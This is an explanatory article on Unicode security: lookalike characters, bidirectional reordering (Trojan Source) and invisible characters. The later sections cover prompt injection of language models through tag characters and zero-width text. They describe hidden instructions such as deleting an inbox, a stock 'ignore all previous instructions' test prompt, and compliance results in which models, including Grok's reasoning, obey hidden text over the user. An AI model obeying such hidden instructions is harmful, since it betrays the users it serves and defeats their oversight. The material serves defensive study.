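Hadley and Pournader suggest also checking which scripts the lookalikes belong to and where the string appears. Neither "circle" in circle.com nor its Cyrillic lookalike "сігсӀе" under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic domain, is unusual. A browser might warn the user if the Cyrillic string appears under .com, or the Latin one under .рф. This rule would still produce some false alarms, since a legitimate domain name can combine a name in one script with an ending in another.

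Developers have complained about the data too. paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* quotes the developer of libu8ident, a library that checks identifiers in C and C++ code, who calls the default list "extremely buggy". The developer reports needing at least 7 manual exceptions for ASCII characters and 12 for Greek. Some of the difficulty may come from using one list for different purposes. Treating 1 and l as alike makes sense when a website compares usernames, but a program can reasonably contain variables called x1 and xl.

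Because the data can cause false alarms, Hadley and Pournader say it should be only "one factor" in a decision. When someone looks up a name, a browser can combine the result with other evidence, such as Google's Safe Browsing list of dangerous websites. When someone registers a name, a match can lead to a "soft no", which the applicant can appeal with more information.

This is a good answer for systems that have other evidence or a person to hear appeals. It doesn't help a filter that automatically rejects every match, because each false alarm becomes a refusal. It also doesn't address missed lookalikes, since a string that isn't flagged may never get a second check.

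### Missing pairs and the 2026 revision

The test can find only the pairs that someone has added to the file, so its coverage depends on which scripts contributors have examined. Hadley and Pournader say that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia "need special attention". The prototypes are often Latin letters, but this doesn't bias the comparison, because any character could represent a shared shape equally well.

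Lookalike pairs can be missing from Unicode's data for years, as the update to Unicode 18.0 shows. In 2018 and 2019, David Corbett suggested many new pairs through the Consortium's web form. Scherer and Hadley (2026) report in *UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations* that Roozbeh Pournader later searched these suggestions for pairs in which both sides are allowed in identifiers. Pournader gave them the highest priority because the general profile blocks neither side. The resulting list has 23 entries, including a few related pairs that Pournader added. Most concern South and Southeast Asian scripts, including ten for Thaana, the script of the Maldives, and five for Khmer.

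One new entry covers the Lao vowel sign ແ, which looks like two copies of the vowel sign ເ. Before it was added, a Lao username with ແ and a lookalike with ເເ had different skeletons, so a website that followed UTS #39 exactly would have accepted both. Scherer and Hadley reported in January 2026 that the data files now included the pairs Corbett had suggested more than six years earlier.

Other additions came from ordinary mistakes. Contributors to the Consortium's database of language and regional settings sometimes typed a danda, the vertical stroke that ends a sentence in Hindi, where the database required the symbol |. The Consortium added 14 single strokes from various scripts as lookalikes of |, and 11 double strokes as lookalikes of ||.

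The revision also removed many lines that the test never used. Step 1 of the skeleton algorithm splits certain characters before the program looks anything up, so a line for the unsplit character has no effect. Ken Lunde, who chairs the Consortium's group on Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, pointed out that the file contained many such lines, and Pournader then found them with a script.

The test never matched Ȧ with Å, or ȧ with å, although two of the lines listed them as lookalikes. Step 1 splits Ȧ into A and a dot, and Å into A and a ring, and the dot and the ring don't count as lookalikes in the data. The two lines could therefore have misled someone who read the file without running the test.

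Removing the lines doesn't change the result for software that follows all four steps, but it can for software that skips step 1 and uses the file as a simple replacement table. For example, the Kelvin sign K (U+212A) looks like the letter K, and the old file mapped one to the other. With the new file, a program has to normalize the Kelvin sign first, or it will miss the likeness.

The Unicode Consortium (2026) announced "significant revisions" to the confusables data in May. *BETA Unicode 18.0.0* described the additions, which emphasize pairs in which at least one side is allowed in identifiers, as only part of a large backlog of public contributions. *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026) provides the final files for version 18.0. The Consortium's main announcement of that version, on September 16, doesn't mention confusables, so a developer who reads only the announcement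 could miss that the results of lookalike checks may have changed.

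## How can text be displayed in a different order from the one in which it is stored?

Hebrew and Arabic are written from right to left, but text in these scripts usually also includes some left-to-right content, such as numbers or brand names and technical terms in Latin letters. A Hebrew sentence that mentions a price therefore runs in both directions on the same line.

Software converts stored order into display order using the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, which the Unicode Consortium (2026) specifies in UAX #9. The algorithm changes only the display. Compilers, search functions and tokenizers work on the stored order, so a language model that receives a file as text processes it in stored order, while a human reviewer reads it in display order.

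### From classes to levels

The algorithm treats each paragraph separately, in four steps.

1. Find the paragraph's direction. If its first letter is Hebrew or Arabic, the paragraph runs from right to left. Otherwise it runs from left to right. An application can also set the direction itself.
2. Look up the class of each character, which determines how it affects its neighbors.
3. Give each character a level. Characters at even levels run from left to right and characters at odd levels from right to left. In an English paragraph, the English is at level 0, a Hebrew phrase is at level 1, and a number inside that phrase is at level 2.
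4. Reverse runs of characters on each line. Start with the highest level and reverse every unbroken run at that level or above. Then go down one level and repeat, ending with the lowest odd level on the line.

| Class | Examples | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Letters of most scripts | Keep their own direction |
| Weak | Digits, plus signs, commas, currency symbols | Digits stay in left-to-right order, but a number's position depends on the letters before it |
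| Neutral | Spaces, most punctuation | Take the direction of the text on both sides, or the surrounding passage's direction if the two sides differ |

Some symbols also change shape. In a right-to-left run, software draws an opening parenthesis as its mirror image so that it still faces the text it encloses. The same rule makes < appear as >.

In this example, adapted from UAX #9, capital letters stand for Hebrew letters, so AB is a variable with a two-letter Hebrew name.

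| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored order | `x + AB == 15` |
| Levels | `000011111122` |
| After reversing level 2 | `x + AB == 51` |
| After reversing levels 1 and 2 | `x + 15 == BA` |

The x comes first, so the line runs left to right. The plus sign and the spaces around it lie between a Latin and a Hebrew letter, so they take the direction of the line and stay at level 0. The number follows a Hebrew letter and goes to level 2. The equals signs and the spaces around them lie between Hebrew and a number that follows Hebrew. The algorithm treats this as right-to-left context, so it puts them at level 1. The first reversal turns 15 into 51, and the second turns it back into 15.

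The program tests whether x plus AB equals 15, but the screen shows a test of whether x plus 15 equals AB. The line contains no invisible characters, and the display software follows the standard exactly.

Web addresses can also be displayed in a misleading order. In `http://EF.GH/IJ/KL`, EF.GH is the website and IJ/KL is the path to a page on it. On a left-to-right line, the address appears as `http://LK/JI/HG.FE`, with the end of the path where a reader expects the website's name.

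### The controls

The default rules also misplace punctuation in ordinary prose. The Consortium gives the example `he said "I NEED WATER!", and expired.` The exclamation mark falls between Hebrew and English text, so it takes the direction of the English sentence and appears at the wrong end of the quotation: `"RETAW DEEN I!"`. The writer can fix this by adding an invisible right-to-left mark after the exclamation mark, which then has right-to-left characters on both sides and appears at the correct end: `"!RETAW DEEN I"`.

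Unicode has twelve such bidirectional controls.

| Control | Code point | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right mark (LRM) | U+200E | Acts like an invisible Latin letter |
| Right-to-left mark (RLM) | U+200F | Acts like an invisible Hebrew letter |
| Arabic letter mark (ALM) | U+061C | Acts like an invisible Arabic letter |
| Left-to-right embedding (LRE) | U+202A | Starts a nested left-to-right passage |
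| Right-to-left embedding (RLE) | U+202B | Starts a nested right-to-left passage |
| Left-to-right override (LRO) | U+202D | Forces the characters after it to run left to right, whatever their class |
| Right-to-left override (RLO) | U+202E | Forces the characters after it to run right to left, whatever their class |
| Pop directional formatting (PDF) | U+202C | Ends the latest open embedding or override |
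| Left-to-right isolate (LRI) | U+2066 | Starts a left-to-right passage that can't affect the order of the text outside it |
| Right-to-left isolate (RLI) | U+2067 | Does the same for a right-to-left passage |
| First strong isolate (FSI) | U+2068 | Starts an isolate that takes its direction from its first strong character |
| Pop directional isolate (PDI) | U+2069 | Ends the latest open isolate and anything still open inside it |

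Embeddings, overrides and isolates all end with the paragraph, even if the writer leaves out the terminator.

Isolates are the newest of the controls. The Consortium added them in Unicode 6.3 because embeddings often disturbed the text around them. Suppose a bookshop's software inserts a Hebrew title into an English template, followed by a price:

`it is called "AN INTRODUCTION TO java" - $19.95 in hardcover.`

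If the software puts the title in a right-to-left isolate, the price stays where it belongs. If it uses an embedding, the price sticks to the Hebrew before it and appears in front of the title:

`it is called "$19.95 - "java OT NOITCUDORTNI NA in hardcover.`

Overrides have legitimate uses, such as displaying part numbers that mix Hebrew letters, Latin letters and digits, but the Consortium advises writers to avoid them wherever possible because of the security risks. It also recommends that web pages set direction with HTML or CSS instead of controls. Software that converts such a page to plain text should insert the equivalent controls to preserve the correct order. An AI assistant that retrieves web pages as text can therefore receive bidirectional controls from a correct conversion, and a filter that treated every control as an attack would flag them. Removing only some of the controls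 can be worse than leaving them all in, since a missing terminator can change the order of the rest of the paragraph.

### Trojan Source

Research at the University of Cambridge led the Consortium to write UTS #55. In *Trojan Source*, first released in 2021, Boucher and Anderson (2023) showed that bidirectional controls could hide malicious logic from a person reading the code. According to the announcement on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog (*Trojan Source*, 2021), the idea came from their earlier attacks on AI, which used overrides, lookalikes and other Unicode features to break toxic-content filters and machine translation.

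Most compilers reject stray invisible characters in code but accept almost anything inside a comment or quoted string. The bidirectional algorithm doesn't take into account where a comment or string ends, so a bidirectional control inside one can move the code next to it on the screen. An attacker can arrange the line so that the displayed version is also valid code.

In one Python example, a program appears to deduct 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. However, a `return` statement that looks like part of a comment ends the function before the deduction, so her balance stays at 100. Other examples display a security check as working code when it is inside a comment, or make part of a string look as if it is outside the string.

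Boucher and Anderson built working examples in twelve languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Each program's code appeared to print nothing, but when run it printed "You are an admin." Only Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, already had any defense. Its compiler rejected embeddings and overrides but accepted isolates, which were enough for the attack.

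The display depended on the software. In October 2021 the researchers tested ten code editors and three code-hosting websites on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, where the software was available. Visual Studio Code and Atom showed the misleading version on all three systems. Emacs showed it on Windows and Ubuntu but displayed underscores on macOS. IntelliJ made the controls visible. GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab showed the misleading version in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Many editors color comments differently from code, but this gave only occasional and inconsistent clues.

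The controls also survive copying and pasting in most browsers, editors and operating systems. A developer who copies an example from a website can bring them into a program without knowing it.

#### Disclosure and response

The researchers sent their first reports on July 25, 2021, and gave suppliers 99 days to prepare before publication on November 1. They contacted nineteen companies and organizations, nine of which eventually committed to releasing a patch. Some recipients quickly dismissed the report because it didn't match a familiar kind of vulnerability. Five paid rewards, averaging $2,246.40.

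In October 2021, MITRE, which issues public catalog numbers for vulnerabilities, assigned CVE-2021-42574 to reordering with bidirectional controls and CVE-2021-42694 to lookalike characters in code. It listed both against the Unicode specification rather than any one compiler.

Suppliers disagreed about whose job it was to fix the problem:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Rust | The compiler reports an error when it finds unescaped controls |
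| GCC, a compiler for C and other languages | Warns about misuse by default |
| LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler | Added checks to a separate tool, but no compiler warning, because of the effect on speed |
| Java | The team called it a problem for code editors, not the language |
| Visual Studio Code | Shows controls and possible lookalikes by default |
| Emacs | Highlights suspicious uses of controls |
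| GitHub | Shows a warning banner and the controls' code points |
| Bitbucket | Shows the controls' code points |
| GitLab | Shows controls and possible lookalikes |

The Node.js project declined to add its own check to Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. In a statement included in *Compilers permit Unicode control and homoglyph characters* (Yarbrough, 2021), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, the project says that the JavaScript standard requires support for these characters and that a program may load a file while already running, when it is too late to block the file. The project recommends scanning files before release.

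Before publication, Boucher and Anderson also looked for real attacks. At their request, GitHub searched more than a billion public code changes from January to mid-October 2021 for unterminated bidirectional controls inside comments and strings. It found 7,444 matches, of which 98.8% were false positives, including file paths that began with an embedding control and badly formed strings in right-to-left languages. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript, an example in a security tool, and two cases in which recipients of the confidential report had tried the technique in public. Rust's developers searched every package ever submitted to the language's main public library and found no attacks.

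The GitHub figures suggest that a warning would rarely interrupt most programmers, but that almost every warning would be false and some of the false ones would go to people writing in Hebrew or Arabic. The search couldn't detect reordering that used no controls, or only directional marks, which have no terminators.

### Why a ban on controls falls short

Boucher and Anderson say the simplest defense is to ban bidirectional controls, and Yarbrough repeats the recommendation. Boucher and Anderson also propose a narrower rule that would forbid only unterminated controls in comments and strings. They argue that this would prevent the controls from distorting code outside the comment or string.

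Leroy and Davis, the editors of UTS #55, give examples that neither rule fully covers. One is a loop in the programming language Ada that appears to go through the Hebrew alphabet. With A for alef, the first letter, and T for tav, the last, the line is:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored | `for Hebrew_Letter in Wide_Character range 'T' .. 'A' loop` |
| Displayed | `for Hebrew_Letter in Wide_Character range 'A' .. 'T' loop` |

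The quotation marks, spaces and dots between the two letters have Hebrew on both sides, so they join the right-to-left run and the letters swap places on screen. In Ada, a range that starts at a later letter and ends at an earlier one is empty, so the loop never runs. The line contains no bidirectional controls, so banning them would not prevent this.

The narrower rule fails on another example, written in C++. The code chooses between two strings for an error message, and right-to-left marks inside the strings make them appear swapped. The program appears to print "encountered 0 errors" when there are no errors, but it prints that message when there are some. The marks need no terminator, so a search for unterminated controls finds nothing.

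A ban also takes away a tool that some programmers need. Leroy and Davis start with a line of C# that prints an error message, then translate the message and one variable name into Hebrew. When the translated line is displayed as ordinary text, the message appears split in two and the values after it appear in the wrong order. Code can become unreadable in this way without any malicious intent, even when all its names are in English and only its comments and messages are in Arabic.

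Boucher and Anderson suggest that developers who need controls in a program's output can write them as escape sequences, visible codes that the program later turns into the characters. Leroy and Davis show that this can also mislead readers. Their example is an Arabic sentence meaning "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google", with both company names in Latin letters. The sentence needs a control at the start to make it run from right to left. If an escape sequence replaces the control, the source code displays YouTube on the left and Google on the right, so an Arabic reader, starting from the right, reads that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. An editor that shows the control as a label but stops applying it causes the same error, so Leroy and Davis recommend showing the label and still applying the control.

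They allow warnings, particularly when a control affects text beyond the comment or string that contains it. Such warnings are a better default than a ban because they target the harmful effect and leave ordinary Hebrew and Arabic text alone, but they still can't detect the Ada loop.

### Displaying code by its structure

The first remedy in UTS #55 changes how text is displayed without changing the file. An editor divides each line into atoms, pieces that must stay whole on the screen, such as a variable name, an operator, a number, a quotation mark or the contents of a string. The editor lays out all the atoms in one direction and applies the bidirectional algorithm only inside each one.

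Ignoring spaces, the atoms in the earlier example are `x`, `+`, `AB`, `==` and `15`. The Hebrew name still runs from right to left, but it no longer moves the number across the equals signs, so the editor displays `x + BA == 15`. The Ada loop appears with tav first, as the compiler reads it. The Trojan Source examples also stop working, because a control inside a comment or string has no effect outside its atom.

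Making every character an atom would be a mistake, because it would force Arabic letters to run from left to right. Leroy and Davis give an Arabic string that looks like a broken spelling of "welcome" when displayed this way, although the program would print "forbidden father".

Microsoft's Visual Studio and Visual Studio Code (since version 1.66) use this method, with a small difference in how they treat comments. The editor must be able to parse the programming language, and sometimes a second language inside it, such as HTML or a search pattern in a string. The same method works for web addresses if the software treats the dots, slashes and the text between them as separate atoms. The address in the earlier example then appears as `http://FE.HG/JI/LK`, with the website first.

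### Converting code to plain text

Programmers also read code in emails, terminal windows and error messages, where the software usually doesn't know the programming language. The second remedy changes the file so that it displays correctly there too. A tool removes unnecessary left-to-right and right-to-left marks between atoms and inserts a left-to-right mark after any atom that ends in right-to-left text. If a comment starts with right-to-left text, the tool puts it in an isolate. It also closes any controls left open in a comment if code follows on the same line. If a string has an unclosed control, the tool reports an error instead of closing it, because adding a character to the string would change what the program does.

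In `x + AB == 15`, the tool adds an invisible left-to-right mark after AB, which keeps the equals signs and the number in place. This doesn't change the program's meaning if the language ignores such marks between atoms. Ada 2012 allows them, and Rust treats them as spaces.

A project can require this conversion for all its code, which protects reviewers whose tools don't display code by its structure. But a strict ban on bidirectional controls would reject the converted files. The conversion can't handle HTML or escape sequences inside strings, and some unmatched parentheses still display incorrectly.

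### Comparing strings as they appear

Reordering also complicates the search for lookalikes. The skeleton test compares the shapes of characters in sequence, so it has to compare them in the order a reader sees. Davis and Suignard define an operation for this called bidiSkeleton, which takes a string and a paragraph direction. It puts the string in display order, moves each combining mark back to after its letter, replaces mirrored symbols with their mirror images, and computes the ordinary skeleton.

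Their example uses two strings that contain the Hebrew letter shin with a dot:

| Step | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| Stored order | Latin A, 1, `<`, shin, dot | Greek Α, shin, dot, `>`, 1 |
| Put in display order | Latin A, 1, `<`, dot, shin | Greek Α, 1, `>`, dot, shin |
| Move marks behind letters | Latin A, 1, `<`, shin, dot | Greek Α, 1, `>`, shin, dot |
| Mirror symbols | Latin A, 1, `<`, shin, dot | Greek Α, 1, `<`, shin, dot |
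| Compute skeleton | Latin A, l, `<`, shin, dot | Latin A, l, `<`, shin, dot |

The two dots are different characters in the original strings, but the confusables data map both to the same prototype. The strings match in a left-to-right paragraph but look different and don't match in a right-to-left one, so a service that displays usernames in both English and Hebrew interfaces would need to test both directions.

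Leroy and Davis reported in 2024 that the Rust compiler, which warns about lookalike names, compared them without first putting their characters in display order. It would therefore miss a pair of names stored as a, alef, 1 and a, 1, alef, which look the same on a left-to-right line because alef is a right-to-left letter.

Reordering takes computing time. For left-to-right display, a program can usually skip it if a name contains no right-to-left characters and no overrides, which can reverse even Latin letters. The standard rules for identifiers already exclude overrides.

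### What an AI reviewer receives

A model that reviews code as text receives the characters in the same order as the compiler. In the Python example, the screen shows the `return` command inside the comment, but in the model's input it comes after the comment ends, where it will run. The misleading display doesn't affect the model directly, but the model still has to work out what the code does with unusual invisible characters in it. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) tested how well GPT models understand code after four kinds of hidden change, one of which reorders the text with a right-to-left override. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't establish how well the coding assistants of late 2026 handle such changes.

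A correct review can also look wrong to its reader. Suppose an AI assistant reports that the Ada loop never runs because it goes from the last Hebrew letter to the first. The developer sees the first letter before the last on screen and may dismiss the report as a mistake. The assistant could avoid this by naming the letters and giving their code points, as in "from tav (U+05EA) to alef (U+05D0)".

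The risk is greater when a person has to approve an action. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which examines the software that lets AI agents edit files and run commands, includes Trojan Source among the threats. It warns that someone who approves a command with administrator rights may be approving a different command from the one on the screen. This can happen even if the model makes no mistake, because the computer runs the command in its stored order rather than the order the person saw.

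An agent that works from screenshots sees text in its displayed order, as a person does. If it reads a command in an image of a terminal and then runs the command from a file, it can approve the text in its displayed order but execute it in its stored order.

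## Which characters are invisible, and do language models act on them?

Besides bidirectional controls, Unicode has other invisible characters that determine where a line may break, whether two letters connect, or which form of a symbol appears. The ones below are all default ignorable, meaning a program that doesn't support them should normally display nothing in their place.

| Family | Code points | Legitimate use |
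|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Marks where a line may break in languages written without spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer |
| Zero-width non-joiner | U+200C | Keeps neighboring letters from connecting, as some Persian words require |
| Zero-width joiner | U+200D | Asks for a closer connection between letters, or combines several emoji into one |
| Word joiner | U+2060 | Prevents a line break, for example before the plus sign in "base+delta" |
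| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | Marks where software may hyphenate a word |
| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | Identify the region in some flag emoji |
| Variation selectors | Mainly U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF | Choose between forms of a character, such as a plain symbol and a colored emoji |

The Unicode Standard's chapter *Special Areas and Format Characters* warns against confusing the word joiner with the zero-width joiner. The first affects line breaks but not how letters connect, and the second does the reverse. Some invisible characters have visible effects in certain positions. A soft hyphen usually appears as a hyphen if the line breaks there, and software that spreads out letters to fill a line may add space at a zero-width space.

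### Why software can't delete them all

Persian letters normally connect to their neighbors. UAX #31, the annex on identifiers, gives the pair نامهای ("names") and نامه‌ای ("a letter"), which contain the same six letters in the same order. In the second word, a non-joiner between the fourth and fifth letters keeps them from connecting. A program that deletes the non-joiner therefore changes "a letter" into "names", and the change is undetectable from the word alone because "names" is also spelled correctly.

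In Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka, the word "Sri" needs a zero-width joiner to merge its consonants into one cluster, ශ්‍රී. Without the joiner, the consonants appear separately and the word looks wrong. Hindi and related languages also use the joiner and the zero-width non-joiner to choose between ways of writing adjacent consonants.

Some emoji also depend on invisible characters. If a program deletes the joiner from the emoji of a woman at a laptop, the reader sees a woman and a separate laptop. The flag of England consists of a black flag, five tag characters for the letters "gbeng", and a closing tag. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* notes that deleting the tags leaves a plain black flag. The company says this affects few flags and won't disrupt most business operations. That is probably true, but England, Scotland and Wales would all have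 the same flag.

### Invisible in one program, visible in another

Whether a character is invisible depends on the software that displays it. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, an October 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, links to a file with twelve tag characters between two square brackets. The post's author saw only the brackets. Several readers saw accented letters and symbols, because their browsers guessed the wrong encoding and displayed each tag's bytes as separate characters. One reader's Safari drew the brackets at different heights. A script that printed the name of each code point revealed all twelve tags.

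*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search for invisible characters. The researchers took the 235 code points that Unicode classes as control or format characters and displayed each one in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. They rejected any that showed a shape or changed the layout, which left 130. The count is incomplete because it omits variation selectors, which Unicode classes as combining marks. The researchers warn that some of the 130 may be visible in other programs.

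All 130 characters survived when the researchers posted them on LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub and copied them back. Far fewer survived in PDFs, where a program could extract 20 in one font but only 2 in another. When the researchers copied the text by hand, they recovered 20 characters from Gmail's PDF viewer, 6 from Acrobat Reader and none from Firefox. A chatbot may therefore receive a different string when a person pastes text from a PDF than when it opens the file itself.

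### How a model reads what a screen doesn't show

Display software draws nothing for these characters, but the code points remain in the text, and most tokenizers turn them into tokens. Li and colleagues tested ten tokenizers, and only one, from an older Google model, ignored any of the 130 characters; it ignored six. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, 64 of the characters each added four tokens to the input, more than many English words add.

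A model also has to work out what the tokens mean, which is fairly easy for tag characters because they mirror ASCII. A tokenizer that works on bytes splits each tag character into fragments that vary with the original letter in a regular way, so a model can learn the correspondence. Cisco's explanation that the tokenizer splits each one into a tag and the original letter is a simplification, because the fragments don't include the ordinary letter. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, suggests that models saw such characters in their training data, but neither source tests its explanation.

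Another researcher, Riley Goodside, made the effect public on January 11, 2024, by showing that ordinary-looking text could contain instructions written in tag characters. When the text was pasted into ChatGPT, the hidden instructions made it create an image. The technique became known as ASCII smuggling. Rehberger pointed out a few days later that models could also put hidden text in their answers. This weakens safeguards that rely on human approval, because a person may forward or approve text without seeing all of it. According to Language Log, by August 2024 Microsoft had fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let attackers steal data through ASCII smuggling.

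AWS describes how such an attack might work on an email assistant. A user asks for a summary of a message that looks harmless but contains an invisible instruction to delete the whole inbox. The assistant follows the instruction, and the emails are gone before the user has any reason to be suspicious.

### Invisible marks in training data

Li and colleagues used invisible characters to help writers and publishers find out whether a company had used their documents for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller collection of text. The researchers dropped nine bidirectional controls from their list of characters and made hidden marks with the remaining 121.

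Each mark has two parts, a cue and a reply. The owner repeats both throughout a document before publishing it. Later, the owner gives a model a passage that contains only the cue. If the model was trained on the document, it may have learned to follow the cue with the reply, even though neither is visible.

To guard against false accusations, the owner receives several marks, publishes one at random and keeps the rest secret. The owner then tests every mark on the model. If the model never trained on the documents, the published mark is no more likely than any other to draw the most replies, so with 20 marks it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of coming first.

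In tests with the open models LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the method detected 96.7% of the marks with no false positives. The marks also survived six common procedures for cleaning training data, although one of them removes seven of the 130 characters. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into another language and back removed every mark. The results show that models can memorize and reproduce invisible text, but not that they obey instructions in it. AI companies and copyright holders have opposing interests here, because a company that removes invisible characters for security may also remove evidence of what it trained on.

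### Reverse CAPTCHA

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions that they receive but people can't see. The title refers to the ordinary CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and software can't.

The test used 30 trivia questions. Each contained a hidden instruction to give a particular wrong answer, so it was easy to tell which text the model had followed. Graves hid the instructions in two ways, as tag characters and as patterns of two different zero-width characters. An instruction of 12 letters and spaces takes 12 tag characters but 96 zero-width ones.

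Graves also varied how much help the models received in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation begins.

| Hint level | What the system prompt said | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about hidden text | Reply with a given word |
| Code points | Certain code points are present and encode an instruction | The same |
| Full | Complete rules for decoding the text | The same |
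| Full, with injection | Complete rules for decoding the text | Ignore all previous instructions and give a particular answer |

The two encodings and four hint levels combined to make eight conditions, and questions without hidden text were a ninth. Graves tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic under each condition, with and without a tool for running Python code. Graves ran most questions three times per condition, for a total of 8,308 outputs. A response counted as compliance only if it gave the hidden answer and left out the correct one.

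| Model | Compliance without tools | Compliance with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

These rates combine both encodings and all four hint levels. Tools made a large difference because a model could write a short program to decode the text instead of interpreting the tokens directly. Elsewhere the paper gives Sonnet's compliance with tools as 47.4%, but that is close to the average of the two columns, so it probably combines the results with and without tools.

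Which encoding got models to follow hidden instructions more often depended on the company that made the model. With tools and hints, Claude Opus 4 followed 100% of the instructions in tag characters but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the zero-width instructions and almost none of the tag instructions. Graves suggests that OpenAI's tokenizers may merge the tag characters. Li and colleagues' tests make this less likely, at least for the GPT-4o generation, since that tokenizer ignored none of their 130 characters and split most of them into several tokens.

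When prompts included an order to ignore previous instructions, Opus's compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9%, while Sonnet's rose from 43.7% to 59.6%. But every prompt with this order also included full decoding rules, and the comparison group appears to include prompts with weaker hints or none, so the extra help may explain some of Sonnet's increase. Opus's decrease is more convincing because it happened despite that help.

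#### Ability and risk

The highest compliance rates, from 69% to 100%, occurred when the system prompt told the model about the hidden text. Without hints or tools, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With tools but no hints, rates ranged from 0% to 11%.

Graves therefore treats the hinted results as measuring whether models can decode hidden text, and the unhinted results as measuring whether they do so on their own. This is the right distinction for most attacks, because someone who controls only a web page can't change an assistant's system prompt, and putting decoding rules in the page's visible text would defeat the purpose of hiding the instruction. The hinted results matter more for systems that take some of their instructions from outsiders, for example in another company's tool description.

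Even so, 11% would be a high rate for an agent that reads thousands of pages without supervision. But the hidden instructions were only to give a wrong answer to a trivia question, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would follow harmful instructions.

### Tests on later models

Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, tested newer models for a tool they built to help teachers detect when students paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the answer. The tool adds an instruction, written in tag characters, for the chatbot to remind the student to work independently and to end its answer with a fixed code. They recommend telling students about the policy and treating a match for the code as a reason for a conversation, not as proof of cheating.

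On August 5, 2026, they gave each of three models two assignments, three times each, with no hints about the hidden text. They also tried two other models through those models' chat products.

| Model | Response to the hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Followed it in 6 of 6 trials |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Followed it in 6 of 6 trials |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Followed it in 6 of 6 trials |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Did not react |
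| Claude Opus 5 | Warned the user about it and did not follow it |

Six trials are too few to establish a precise rate, since a model that complied 80% of the time would still have about a one in four chance of complying all six times. But the results are very different from the 1.1% in Graves's test, and the models' age can't be the whole explanation. Aiersilan and colleagues also report that Claude 3, 3.5 and 4 followed the instruction every time, although those ratings draw partly on other people's reports.

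The most likely explanation is that the hidden instructions required different things. Graves's instruction conflicted with the visible question, so the model had to answer wrongly to comply, whereas a chatbot could complete the assignment and still add the reminder and the code. A low compliance rate on Reverse CAPTCHA therefore doesn't show that a model will ignore a hidden request to add something, such as a link, to an otherwise correct answer.

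Aiersilan and colleagues also tested whether the user's visible instructions could override the hidden one. When the user told the model to ignore instructions in the pasted text, or to treat that text only as data, no model followed the hidden instruction in more than one of six trials. Asking for an answer with no reminders or extra lines was less reliable. It worked every time with Gemini 3.6 Flash, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still added the code in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five. In Grok's chat product, the visible reasoning described the conflict between the instructions and concluded in favor of the hidden one.

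These tests date from the summer of 2026. Models released since then may respond differently, just as Claude's responses changed between version 4 and Opus 5.

### What providers remove

A provider can delete tag characters before the model receives them, as OpenAI appears to do in ChatGPT. Li and colleagues asked three chatbots to repeat text containing their 130 invisible characters. DeepSeek and Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, reproduced all 130, while ChatGPT reproduced only 32, or 33 when the text was in a file. Unicode has 97 tag characters, all in the categories that the researchers searched. If all 97 were among the 130, removing them would leave 33.

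This match suggests that ChatGPT removed the tag characters and kept most other invisible characters. Similar filtering could explain why GPT-5.2 followed almost no instructions written in tag characters in Graves's test. However, that test used OpenAI's API, which may handle text differently from ChatGPT.

Google, by contrast, said it would take no action after FireTail, a security company, reported the problem in Gemini on September 18, 2025. According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, Google considers the technique social engineering, which works by tricking the user, rather than a security flaw. Google's position leaves users responsible for catching text they can't see, although Google has a point that removing tag characters would not stop prompt injection in general.

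Reports about other companies partly conflict. Cyber Security News described FireTail's 2025 tests, which can be compared with the 2026 results of Aiersilan and colleagues:

| Product or model family | FireTail's tests, 2025 | Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Appeared to remove tags | No response from recent models, probably because of filtering |
| Claude | Appeared to remove tags | Versions 3 to 4 followed them; Opus 5 gave a warning |
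| Gemini | Vulnerable | Followed them |
| Grok | Vulnerable | Followed them |
| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | Followed them in a minority of trials |

The two sources disagree about whether tag characters reach Claude. Graves's results show that they did reach Claude models through Anthropic's developer interface. FireTail may have tested a product with an additional filter, or it may have assumed the characters were filtered because a model didn't respond to them.

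When a model doesn't follow a hidden instruction, it is hard to tell whether it ignored the instruction or never received it. Aiersilan and colleagues say Mistral's larger models didn't follow such instructions because their tokenizers lose the tag characters. But Le Chat could repeat every invisible character that Li and colleagues gave it, so at least one Mistral product received them. Asking a model to repeat the text is a better test of what reaches it than checking whether it follows the instruction.

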